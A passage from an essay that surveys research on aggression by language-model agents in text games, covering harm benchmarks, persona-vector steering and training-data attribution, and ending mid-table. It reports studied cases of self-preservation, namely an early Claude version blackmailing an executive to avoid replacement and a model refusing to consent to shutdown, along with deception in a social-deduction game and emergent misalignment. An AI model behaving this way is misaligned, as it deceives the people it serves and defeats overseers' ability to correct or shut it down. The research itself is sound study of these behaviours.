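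P(a) = exp Q(o, a) / Σ exp Q(o, a′)

where the sum runs over all 30 proposals. In Zork's living room, for example, CALM's proposals include moving the rug, which reveals a trap door. Across 28 games, the agent's average score was 69% higher than that of the best earlier method. Yao and colleagues had left transcripts of those 28 games out of the training data, so CALM had learned how people generally play and not how to solve these particular games.

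In CALM, the two explanations correspond to separate parts of one agent. The transcripts determine which moves the agent considers, and the points determine how it ranks them. The agent cannot make an attack that the transcripts never led it to consider, however many points the attack would earn, but it gradually learns to avoid an attack that earns nothing. A modern language model handles both in a single network, which makes the two influences hard to tell apart.

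Players in the transcripts mostly do things other than fight, and their most common commands include "north", "take all" and "examine". But even if attacks are rare overall, they can still be the usual response to meeting a troll.

### Better data and more harm

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm that such agents do. It used Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 commercial text adventures, including Zork, in which earlier researchers had labelled harmful actions. The labels cover killing, theft, trespassing and harm to the player, such as getting drunk, so the scores measure more than aggression. The team showed a sample of labelled scenes to human judges, who agreed with the label of good or bad 67% of the time.

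Like CALM, every agent in the table has one part that proposes moves and another that chooses among them. Completion is the share of available points an agent earned.

| Agent | How it was trained | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Human transcripts | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| CMPS | Human transcripts, plus a morality model that discourages harmful moves during play | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| CMPS+ | As CMPS, with added data on valid moves | 2.16 | 3.62% |
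| GALAD | Both sets of data, with harmful moves counting less | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD− | Both sets of data, with harmful moves counting more | 2.20 | 3.49% |

Programs that could play perfectly, not people, collected the added data from 31 other games, recording the commands that would change something in each situation. With this data, completion rose by 6.8% and harm by 46%. (The paper gives 6.3% and 31.4% because it divides each difference by the higher score instead of the lower one.) Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the data "contain a bias that skews agents towards harmful behaviors".

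This result could also reflect how well the agent knows the game's commands. A text game cannot parse a badly worded command to stab a character, so the command has no effect. An agent that has learned more valid commands will change more things in the game and do more harm, even if its training data do not favor violence.

The human transcripts may also have been just as harmful as the new data. CALM, which learned from the transcripts alone and had no morality model, did more harm than CMPS+. Perhaps the new data mainly supplied harmful moves that the morality model failed to recognise because it had learned from everyday situations rather than dungeons. An agent with both sets of data, no morality model and no reweighting of moves would have helped to settle this, but the study did not include one.

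#### When harm advances the game

Harmful moves are often the ones that advance an adventure. Zork gives points to a player who breaks into a house and reaches its kitchen. Holding back can also be fatal. Gerrits mentions a run that ended in death after the model failed to kill a stunned, unarmed monster. Good players seek points, so an agent that copies them will do some of the same harm as an agent that seeks points itself. Either explanation would predict a rise in both harm and completion.

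But much of the extra harm in CMPS+ did not help the agent progress. Harm rose in 19 of the 25 games, and in nine of those the agent earned no more points than before. In Moonmist, a mystery set in a castle, harm more than tripled while completion fell from 9.3% to 8.2%. Another version of GALAD, which used the benchmark's own labels to avoid harm while it learned, had a harm score of 0.45 and still reached 3.52% completion. None of these agents got far, however, so they may never have reached the places where killing is necessary.

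#### Giving harmful moves less weight

GALAD offers better evidence about the effect of training text. Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments, to estimate the probability that each move in the data was bad. They then weighted the training loss accordingly:

weighted loss = λ × (1 − P(bad | c, a)) × loss

Here λ is a constant. A move that Delphi rated as bad with complete confidence had zero weight, which is almost the same as deleting it from the transcripts. For GALAD−, the researchers reversed the weighting to give bad moves more weight.

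GALAD and GALAD− had the same transcripts, games and rewards, but GALAD did 43% less harm and completed slightly more of the games. Changing the weight of harmful examples in the training text therefore reduced harm without making the agent worse at the games, as the genre explanation predicts.

However, GALAD's design made this result likely. The agent can choose only from the moves that its generator proposes, so if the generator has learned to avoid stabbing, the agent rarely has the option to stab. A large language model has no such limit. Even if it had never read about a fight in a text game, it might know enough from other text to work out that a sword can kill a troll.

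### Playing with the official hints

In the 1980s, the publisher of these games also sold hint booklets, which answered players' questions in steps, from a vague hint to an explicit one. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 25 of the publisher's games, 24 of which are also in Jiminy Cricket. Each model played with and without the booklets in its prompt, for up to 500 moves per game. The researchers labelled the steps needed to finish each game and measured progress as the share of these steps that a model completed. They measured harm by adding up the severity of a model's harmful actions in each game and averaging the totals.

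| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 15.4 | 23.0 |
| Average of all 22 | 18.9% | 36.6% | 16.0 | 16.9 |

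The hints nearly doubled average progress but barely changed average harm. The effect on harm differed between stronger and weaker players. Average harm rose from 17.9 to 21.4 among the nine models that gained more than 20 percentage points of progress from the hints, and fell slightly, from 14.7 to 13.7, among the other 13.

All the models had the same booklets in their prompts, so more text about an adventure game was not enough to make a model more harmful. Harm tended to rise in the models that used the hints to get further, which suggests that some of the harm was necessary for progress. But each model played each game only once per condition, so the figures for individual models are noisy. The comparison may also understate the harm done by the best-performing models, because a run stopped when the model finished the game, and GPT-5 finished five games with hints and none without.

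#### Harm by models that are stuck

Phan and colleagues extended the games to 800 moves for five of the models, and the results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models do harm because progress requires it. Without hints, the extra moves raised these models' average progress only from 26.5% to 30.2%, while average harm rose from 16.0 to 27.2. Harm grew by 70% with 60% more moves, so the models did harm at least as fast when they were mostly stuck as when they were advancing.

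A player who has run out of ideas may reasonably start hitting things to see what happens. The models may also have fallen back on what adventure players usually try, or they may simply have repeated themselves. Phan and colleagues noticed that models repeated earlier actions more often as the history grew longer, and the same theft or attack could count several times. The totals are not enough to tell which of these happened, but a breakdown by type of harm would be a useful start.

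GPT-5 is the newest model in the paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have since got much further in some of the same games, but Cui and colleagues recorded their points but not their harm. These models should do more harm than GPT-5 did if harm comes mainly with progress, and less if it comes mainly from being stuck.

### Following a walkthrough and trying to win

Walkthroughs explain how to win, so a model following one usually makes the same moves as a model trying to win. A model that returns to the walkthrough after an unexpected death is doing more than reciting, because it has to work out where it is and how to get back to the plan. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. The model's goal may still have come from the walkthrough.

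The prompts also make the source of the aggression harder to identify. Cui and colleagues and Phan and colleagues told their models to finish the game, so a model that killed a troll may have been following that instruction. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, by contrast, the prompt set no goal, and nobody had written a walkthrough when GPT-4o played. The model cannot have been replaying a known solution when it attacked its neighbour, although it could have been following a more general pattern from stories and games.

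Editing a famous game would distinguish a model that is replaying a walkthrough from one that is trying to win. In a changed version of Zork, the troll could offer to let the player through, and the game's text could include a warning that killing it would bring down the roof of the passage. A model trying to win would accept the offer, while one replaying the walkthrough would attack anyway, much as the model in Arghal and colleagues' maze fetched a key that opened nothing.

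Cui and colleagues recommend writing entirely new games, because even an obscure game can enter the next round of training data once someone publishes a transcript. A model can't have memorized the solution to a new game, but it could still attack the first monster it meets because players in other games so often do. To detect that habit, the new game would need monsters that are worth more alive than dead, and the player would have to learn this before the first fight.

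## Steering a model's persona

A model that attacks the first monster it meets may be playing a character who would do so. Researchers can strengthen or weaken such a character through steering, which means changing the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the story, the payoffs or the training text. Steering has changed how models share money, whether they cooperate and how often they resort to blackmail, but none of the steering experiments covered here counted attacks on other characters in a text game.

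### From contrasting prompts to a direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token is represented by a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many character traits seem to correspond to directions in this space. In 2025, Chen and colleagues named these directions "persona vectors" and extracted them for traits including evil and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

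Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the same procedure, which for the evil trait has four steps:

1. Put the same questions to the model under two kinds of prompt, one that asks for an evil character and one that asks for a harmless character.
2. Have another model score the answers, and keep only those that are coherent and show the intended character.
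3. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the evil one to get the direction, v.

To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer for each token:

h′ = h + αv

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the subtraction cancels much of what they have in common. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense, so researchers check that steered answers are coherent.

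Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this method to find when the evil direction forms in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved during pretraining. A working direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early versions still made the finished assistant more evil. Post-training weakened the trait, mainly at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but did not remove the direction. The evil persona in a post-trained model therefore seems to come from pretraining, as Marks and colleagues' account of personas predicts.

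Chen and colleagues found that steering toward a trait usually works better than steering away from it. This is inconvenient for research on aggression, because weakening a trait to see whether the attacks stop is more informative than strengthening it.

### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

Contrasting prompts can only find traits that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can find others. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

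h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, called a feature or latent, and each f is the strength of that feature. On any given token, f is zero for nearly all features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then steer with d instead of v.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method to study why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

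The team used 44 test prompts to compare the activity of 2.1 million features before and after such training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Weakening these features in the misaligned models made them behave better.

The most powerful feature was a "toxic persona", which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain. Four of the other nine features concerned fiction, including one for conflict in fan fiction, and several concerned sarcasm. The bad advice seems to have brought out characters the model had learned from stories and satire, which supports a version of the genre explanation. *Data Attribution of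 Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in open models, and steering with a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Rewards can bring out these characters too. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers, without showing it any examples. The model also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a number, not a description of a character, so the model had probably learned the character already. A model that becomes aggressive through reward training may therefore be imitating a character from its pretraining text.

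### Steering models in strategic games

The OpenAI study used questions as test prompts, and a model that gives villainous answers may not make villainous moves in a game. Sun and Zhang (2026) measured moves in *Persona Vectors in Games*. They extracted an altruism direction from Qwen 2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then had the steered model play games such as the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

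Steering away from altruism had little effect, and at high strengths it made the model more generous again. Selfishness may therefore have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism. If aggression also has its own direction, researchers will need to extract that direction, since subtracting kindness may not make a model aggressive.

Sun and Zhang also found that a steered model's words and moves can change in opposite ways. When they strengthened the forgiveness direction, the model sounded more forgiving toward a partner that had betrayed it but entrusted that partner with less money.

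Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3-8B along a direction in its activations, which raised its probability of defecting in the prisoner's dilemma from 60.7% to 99.5%. By setting the activations' component along that direction to different values, they could move the probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5% while the model's text stayed fluent. These figures are probabilities for the model's next word in prepared scenarios, not results from complete games.

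In the same study, three larger models cooperated in every round when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" but kept the payoffs the same, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. A direction that seems to control aggression could likewise be tied to the word "attack" instead of to what an attack does.

#### Less harm for the same points

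*Representation Engineering* (2023) comes closest to testing how steering affects violence in text games. It used 30 games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The researchers trained small add-ons, rather than adding a fixed vector, to shift the activations of two Llama 2 chat models toward or away from immorality and power-seeking.

| Model | Steering | Points | Immorality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toward immorality and power | 16.8 | 110.0 |
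| Llama 2 7B | None | 19.5 | 100.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Away from both | 19.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Toward immorality and power | 17.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 17.7 | 96.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | Away from both | 18.8 | 92.4 |

Steering away from immorality reduced harm by 4% to 7% without lowering scores, so that part of the harm was not necessary for the scores the models achieved. This is weak evidence that some of the harm came from the character the model was playing. But the benchmark covers thirteen kinds of ethical violation, as Mujtaba and colleagues explain, so a lower total does not show that the models killed less. The effect is also small, and these early models were weak players.

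#### Lies that steering did not stop

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *The Secret Agenda*. In their game, adapted from the board game *Secret Hitler*, the model secretly leads the Fascist team. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and lying gives it the best chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers also tested six models with the teams renamed Snails and Slugs, and all six still lied.

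The team then adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B whose labels mentioned deception or related ideas. The model kept lying even when the team turned these features down as far as possible. The goal explanation predicts that the model will keep lying both when the story changes and when a deceitful character is suppressed, because lying still helps it win.

However, the features may not have represented deception. Another AI system had written their labels, and in a separate test on a Gemma model, most features with such labels were inactive while the model lied, and turning down an inactive feature should change nothing. The researchers also ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and did not include a version in which honesty won the game.

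### Desperation and blackmail

A model facing replacement is in a situation more like a survival game. In a test from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive over the affair in 22% of trials. The released version rarely does so.

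The researchers steered this early version with directions taken from fiction. They had Claude write 1,200 very short stories for each of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, full paper of the same title). Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. When they turned "calm" down, one response read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

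Directions from stories about desperate people can therefore change what an AI assistant does under threat. That supports the genre explanation, but desperation might also work by making the model more likely to protect itself. The results for anger help to separate these explanations. Moderate anger increased blackmail, while strong anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company. This was still harmful, but the model could no longer use the secret to avoid replacement. So strong enough steering can produce aggression without a useful purpose, but the unsteered model's blackmail may still have had one.

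### Villains who lose their cunning

Post-training may also change how a model plays villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters and had AI judges deduct points for out-of-character behaviour. Moral paragons scored an average of 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.13, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.61. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble even with characters who were selfish but not malicious.

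Deceit and hypocrisy were among the villain traits on which models lost the most points. In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers were supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had them try to outwit each other. Yi and colleagues say that models often replace cunning with crude aggression, and suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary hostility.

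The claim about crude aggression comes from reading examples rather than counting them, and no base models were tested. Villains make up only 2.6% of portrayals in the collection the characters came from. If villains are as rare in training text, models may have had less practice with them.

If Yi and colleagues are right, post-training could make a model's villains more openly violent without making them more harmful. In a survival game, a cunning villain might befriend its neighbour and take its food later, while a crude one would attack on the first turn. The crude villain would score as more aggressive on a count of attacks. Steering a base model and its post-trained version toward the same villain would show whether post-training causes this difference.

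### What steering could settle

On a grid like Masumori and Ikegami's, researchers could weaken a survivor or villain persona in some games and leave it alone in others. In each condition, attacks would yield energy in only half of the games. If the model stopped attacking even when attacks yielded energy, but still gathered food as well as before, that would support the genre explanation. If it kept attacking only when attacks yielded energy, that would support the goal explanation. If it stopped both attacking and gathering food, the steering might have damaged its ability to play.

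Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, show that steering can reduce harm without this kind of damage. They extracted directions for 275 roles and compared them with the model's default Assistant character. The difference between the Assistant's average activations and those of the other roles gave them a direction v, which they used to keep the model close to the Assistant:

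h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h·v measures how Assistant-like the activations are. If h·v is below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other abilities. But the Assistant is also trained to be harmless, so if the same method ended attacks in a survival game, the model may have stopped attacking because it became more harmless rather than because it stopped following a survival story.

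A persona might also supply the goal. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that tracks which of two tasks the model prefers. Adding it to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's moved the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The direction came from the Assistant's choices, yet it also controlled the choices of other personas, including an evil one. The persona seems to determine the model's preferences, while partly shared machinery turns them into choices. If attacks work this way, removing a survivor persona would also remove the goal of surviving, and the genre and goal explanations would both be partly right.

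#### Directions that carry too much

A direction named after a genre may represent general harmfulness. The evil direction comes from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so weakening it could stop attacks in any story. Conversely, a direction that only measures distance from the Assistant can fail to capture differences in harmfulness. In Lu and colleagues' results, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

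The label "survivor" is ambiguous. It is one of the 275 roles Lu and colleagues studied, and in Llama 3.3 70B it lies near "idealist" and "altruist" on one of the main dimensions along which roles differ. The role may therefore represent a person who has recovered from hardship more than a ruthless castaway. Directions can also respond to particular words regardless of context. An immorality detector in *Representation Engineering* responded to the words "use the gun" even in harmless text.

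The choice of prompts is another source of error. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their extraction on fresh prompts, they got a direction almost at right angles to the original, and fixing the model's activations along it had little effect on cooperation. Gilg and colleagues found that the meaning of a direction can depend on the persona. Strengthening the preference direction made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably make the Assistant more evil.

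Researchers could guard against these problems by comparing several directions in the same game, such as those for a ruthless survivor, a survivor who shares food and a villain from an office drama, along with a random direction of equal size. The genre explanation would have the strongest support if only the ruthless survivor direction changed the attack rate.

#### What a model can do and what it did

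If strengthening a villain direction makes a peaceful model attack, this shows that the direction is enough to produce attacks. Other models may still attack for a different reason.

Removing the direction from a model that already attacks is a better test than adding it, and the two can give different results. In one experiment in *Representation Engineering*, a direction for how good or bad a situation is could steer Llama 2's writing, but removing it barely reduced the model's accuracy at judging situations. The model evidently had other ways to make the judgment. Wang and colleagues tested emergent misalignment both ways, and found that strengthening the toxic persona made a normal model misaligned, while weakening it improved models that were already misaligned.

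A comparable test for text games needs a model that attacks without being steered and whose activations researchers can change. GPT-4o attacked more often than any other model on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, and OpenAI has a sparse autoencoder for it. The company could place two GPT-4o agents side by side without food, check whether the toxic persona becomes active before an attack, and then reduce its activation.

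## Tracing behaviour to training documents

If OpenAI ran that test and found the toxic persona active before an attack, it would know which character GPT-4o was playing, but not which training text it came from. The source could be survival stories, walkthroughs or something else. Data attribution methods estimate which training documents contributed to an output or an internal feature. Researchers can search the training data for the model's words, rank documents by how strongly they activate a feature, or calculate how much each document changed the model's answer. None of the studies covered here traced an attack in a text game, but they did trace related behaviour, such as a plea not to be shut down, villainous answers and bad advice.

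### Searching for the model's own words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish all their training data. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining and post-training, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.
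2. Keep the most unusual stretches, judged by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer because the researchers sorted the training data in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. OLMo could have learned the phrase from other documents, or put it together from common words.

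Text matching also works better for what a model says than for what it decides. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral choices made by the same OLMo model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. This is partly because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it. An attack on Masumori and Ikegami's grid is also hard to trace, because the move is just a number after the word "Attack:" and a search for it would find countless irrelevant documents. A search for the agent's apology to its neighbour might find a novel, but that would explain the apology better than the attack.

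### Ranking documents by an internal feature

Researchers can also start with a feature inside the model and search for documents that activate it. Vetter and colleagues used this method to study the origins of emergent misalignment.

The researchers first had to find features that caused harmful answers. They fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned matching copies on good advice about the same subjects. Comparing the copies let them discount changes caused only by the subject matter. Models trained on the bad advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and subject.

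The researchers picked 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant from those whose activity had changed most, and steered the well-behaved models with them. Twenty-five of these features produced misaligned answers while at least 90% of answers stayed coherent. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 that responds to requests for an evil, uncensored assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 also produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning did (35% compared with 27.5%). Steering and fine-tuning had about the same effect in Llama, and steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misaligned answers in the three models where the researchers tried them, so steering alone does not explain the misalignment.

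In the models trained on bad advice, weakening a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations reduced the share of misaligned answers from between 17% and 27.5% to below 1%.

A violent text game might activate some of the 25 features. One in Gemma 3 responds to killing and justifications for it, and one in Gemma 2 responds to heists and assassinations. Steering with either one made 12.5% of answers misaligned. Steering with Qwen's strongest feature, which responds to claims that the end justifies the means, made 16% misaligned. If such a feature caused an attack, the attack's goal would come from the character the model was playing.

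#### Villains, abuse and sarcasm on the web

The researchers then scored one million web documents on 23 of these features. A document's score is the feature's average activation over its n tokens:

score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Documents that are about the feature's subject throughout tend to have a higher average than those with a single striking word. For each feature, the team examined the 1,000 documents with the highest scores.

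Many of these documents were about dark fictional characters, often from fan sites or role-play. Others were about domination and harm, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. Features for sarcasm picked out texts with a mocking tone, many of them blogs and opinion posts, on a wide range of subjects.

Vetter and colleagues do not mention survival stories or game walkthroughs among these patterns. This does not show that such texts are harmless, because the team chose features that make an assistant give villainous answers to questions, not ones that make a player attack. The patterns do include stories of abuse and vigilantes, which suggests that a search limited to adventure fiction could miss relevant documents.

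#### Can the documents produce the behaviour?

A feature that responds to villains will respond to any text about villains, including text written after the model was trained. A document's high score therefore does not show that the model learned anything from it. As a partial test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the top documents for three features.

The team prepared the documents in two ways. For one set, a language model wrote a question for each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the content and tone of the human text. For the other, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The team also ran both versions with randomly chosen documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3, with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate in every run.

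| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human text, top documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human text, random documents | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs, top documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs, random documents | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human text did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was the 4.6% in the table, about 11 of 240 answers, and it came from a model that had become incoherent nearly a third of the time. The top documents also lost their advantage over random human text in the other models. With the same settings, random documents produced slightly more misalignment in both Gemma 2 (3.8% against 2.3%) and Llama (2.5% against 1.3%).

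Synthetic pairs worked better, and their content mattered. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the top documents as with pairs based on random ones. Pairs made from documents selected using Gemma 3's feature also worked on Gemma 2, which gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after fine-tuning on them. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics are less certain than they look, because each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model's repeated answers to eight questions.

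It is unclear why the synthetic pairs worked better. Their format may have helped, since the models are designed for questions and answers and often wrote something like a web page after training on raw web pages. Machine-written prose may also have some property that human prose lacks. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character learned earlier to the model's role as the assistant, rather than teaching a new one. If so, fine-tuning a finished assistant on a story could have little effect even if thousands of similar stories had taught the model that character during pretraining. The failure of the human text is therefore weak evidence against the genre explanation.

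The developers of these four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues took the million documents from the open collection used for OLMo 3 instead. It is not known whether the models were trained on these documents. The ranking also shows only a correlation between documents and features. Vetter and colleagues say that a direct test would add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they could not afford.

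### Influence functions

Influence functions come closer to a causal estimate. They approximate how the model's answer would change if its developers added one more copy of a document to the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a training document z on an answer is

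I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula has three parts:

- ∇f(θ) is the query gradient. The quantity f is the log-probability of the answer under study, and its gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's loss, or prediction error, on document z. Training on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
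- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place and z can move them very little.

A document therefore has a high influence if learning from it would change the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely, and the rest of the training data would not counteract that change.

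Suppose a model had only two parameters. The answer's gradient is (2, 1), training on the document pushes the parameters by (1, 3), and the loss curves four times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second. Then

I(z) = (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 3)/1 = 3.5

Without the Hessian, the result would be 5. An influence of 1 means one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

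The full Hessian for a model with 52 billion parameters would have 52 billion rows and columns, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it. They also could not search all the training data, but they scanned at least 10 million passages in most experiments.

### What lay behind a plea not to be shut down

In one test, Grosse and colleagues used a conversation in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant, an early version of Anthropic's, refused and wrote, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning." The researchers looked for the training passages that made four smaller pretrained models more likely to produce this reply.

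For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which the crew are about to leave and Hal, the computer from Arthur C. Clarke's *Odyssey* novels, asks them for their reasons. The second most influential was a survival story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. A search of passages that shared words with the query turned up a different kind of text, in which a chronically ill person's body parts argue about their pain.

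The passage about the man in the desert is the most relevant to text games because it contains no AI. A story about a human in danger seems to have made an AI's plea for its life more likely, which fits Shanahan and colleagues' account of apparent self-preservation. However, the man does not attack anyone. He waves feebly at the snake, and it leaves him alone. The passage is evidence that survival stories can teach a model to want to live, or to talk as if it did, but it is not evidence that they teach a model to kill.

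The smallest model, with 810 million parameters, gave very different results. Its top passages shared words with the reply but not its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing".

When asked about its goals in a second test, the assistant replied that it wanted to gather resources, survive and defend itself against hostile agents. For the smallest of the four models, the passage that most influenced this reply was a jumble of text about Minecraft servers, in which the aim of a game was to "gather resources, survive and defend yourself against the environment and other hostile players". For the largest, it was an article explaining that a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.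 The most influential passages therefore seem to become more abstract as models get larger. The four models came from work published in 2022, so this does not show which passages would most influence a current model.

#### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was probably imitating characters rather than planning. If the model's plea had come from planning, they would have expected to find influential passages about complex plans, but they found none. They called this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan could come from many documents, none of which stands out.

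Influence functions may also be biased toward detecting imitation. The formula describes small changes around the finished model, and the researchers expect it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits, the internal machinery a model might need for planning. The method could therefore find stories whose wording the model imitates but miss whatever led it to reason about consequences.

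The distinction is even harder to draw for the article about the coffee robot, because it describes a machine that protects itself and also explains why doing so serves its goal. A model could learn from it to imitate the machine or to follow the argument, and the influence score would not show which.

Even the most influential passages contributed little. An influence of 0.1 raises an answer's probability by about 10%. Influences above that were rare, and no passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight answers analysed. The answers must have come from many passages together. If survival stories cause attacks in text games, a single novel is unlikely to be the cause.

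A passage also had much more influence when words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. If the same holds for attacks, a castaway story that describes hunger and then a killing should influence a starving agent more than a murder mystery that starts with the body and reveals the motive at the end.

### How reliable is attribution?

Researchers can check an influence score by retraining a model on different data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-style models in *Under the Influence*. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one model with the sentences containing it and another without them. They could then confirm that a model had learned it from those sentences, and test whether influence functions identified those sentences.

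The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern itself. Similarly, a document that influences an attack in a game might share the grid, the energy counts or the short commands with the prompt but have nothing to do with violence.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on a behaviour closer to aggression. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again, repeating each version 12 times.

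| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

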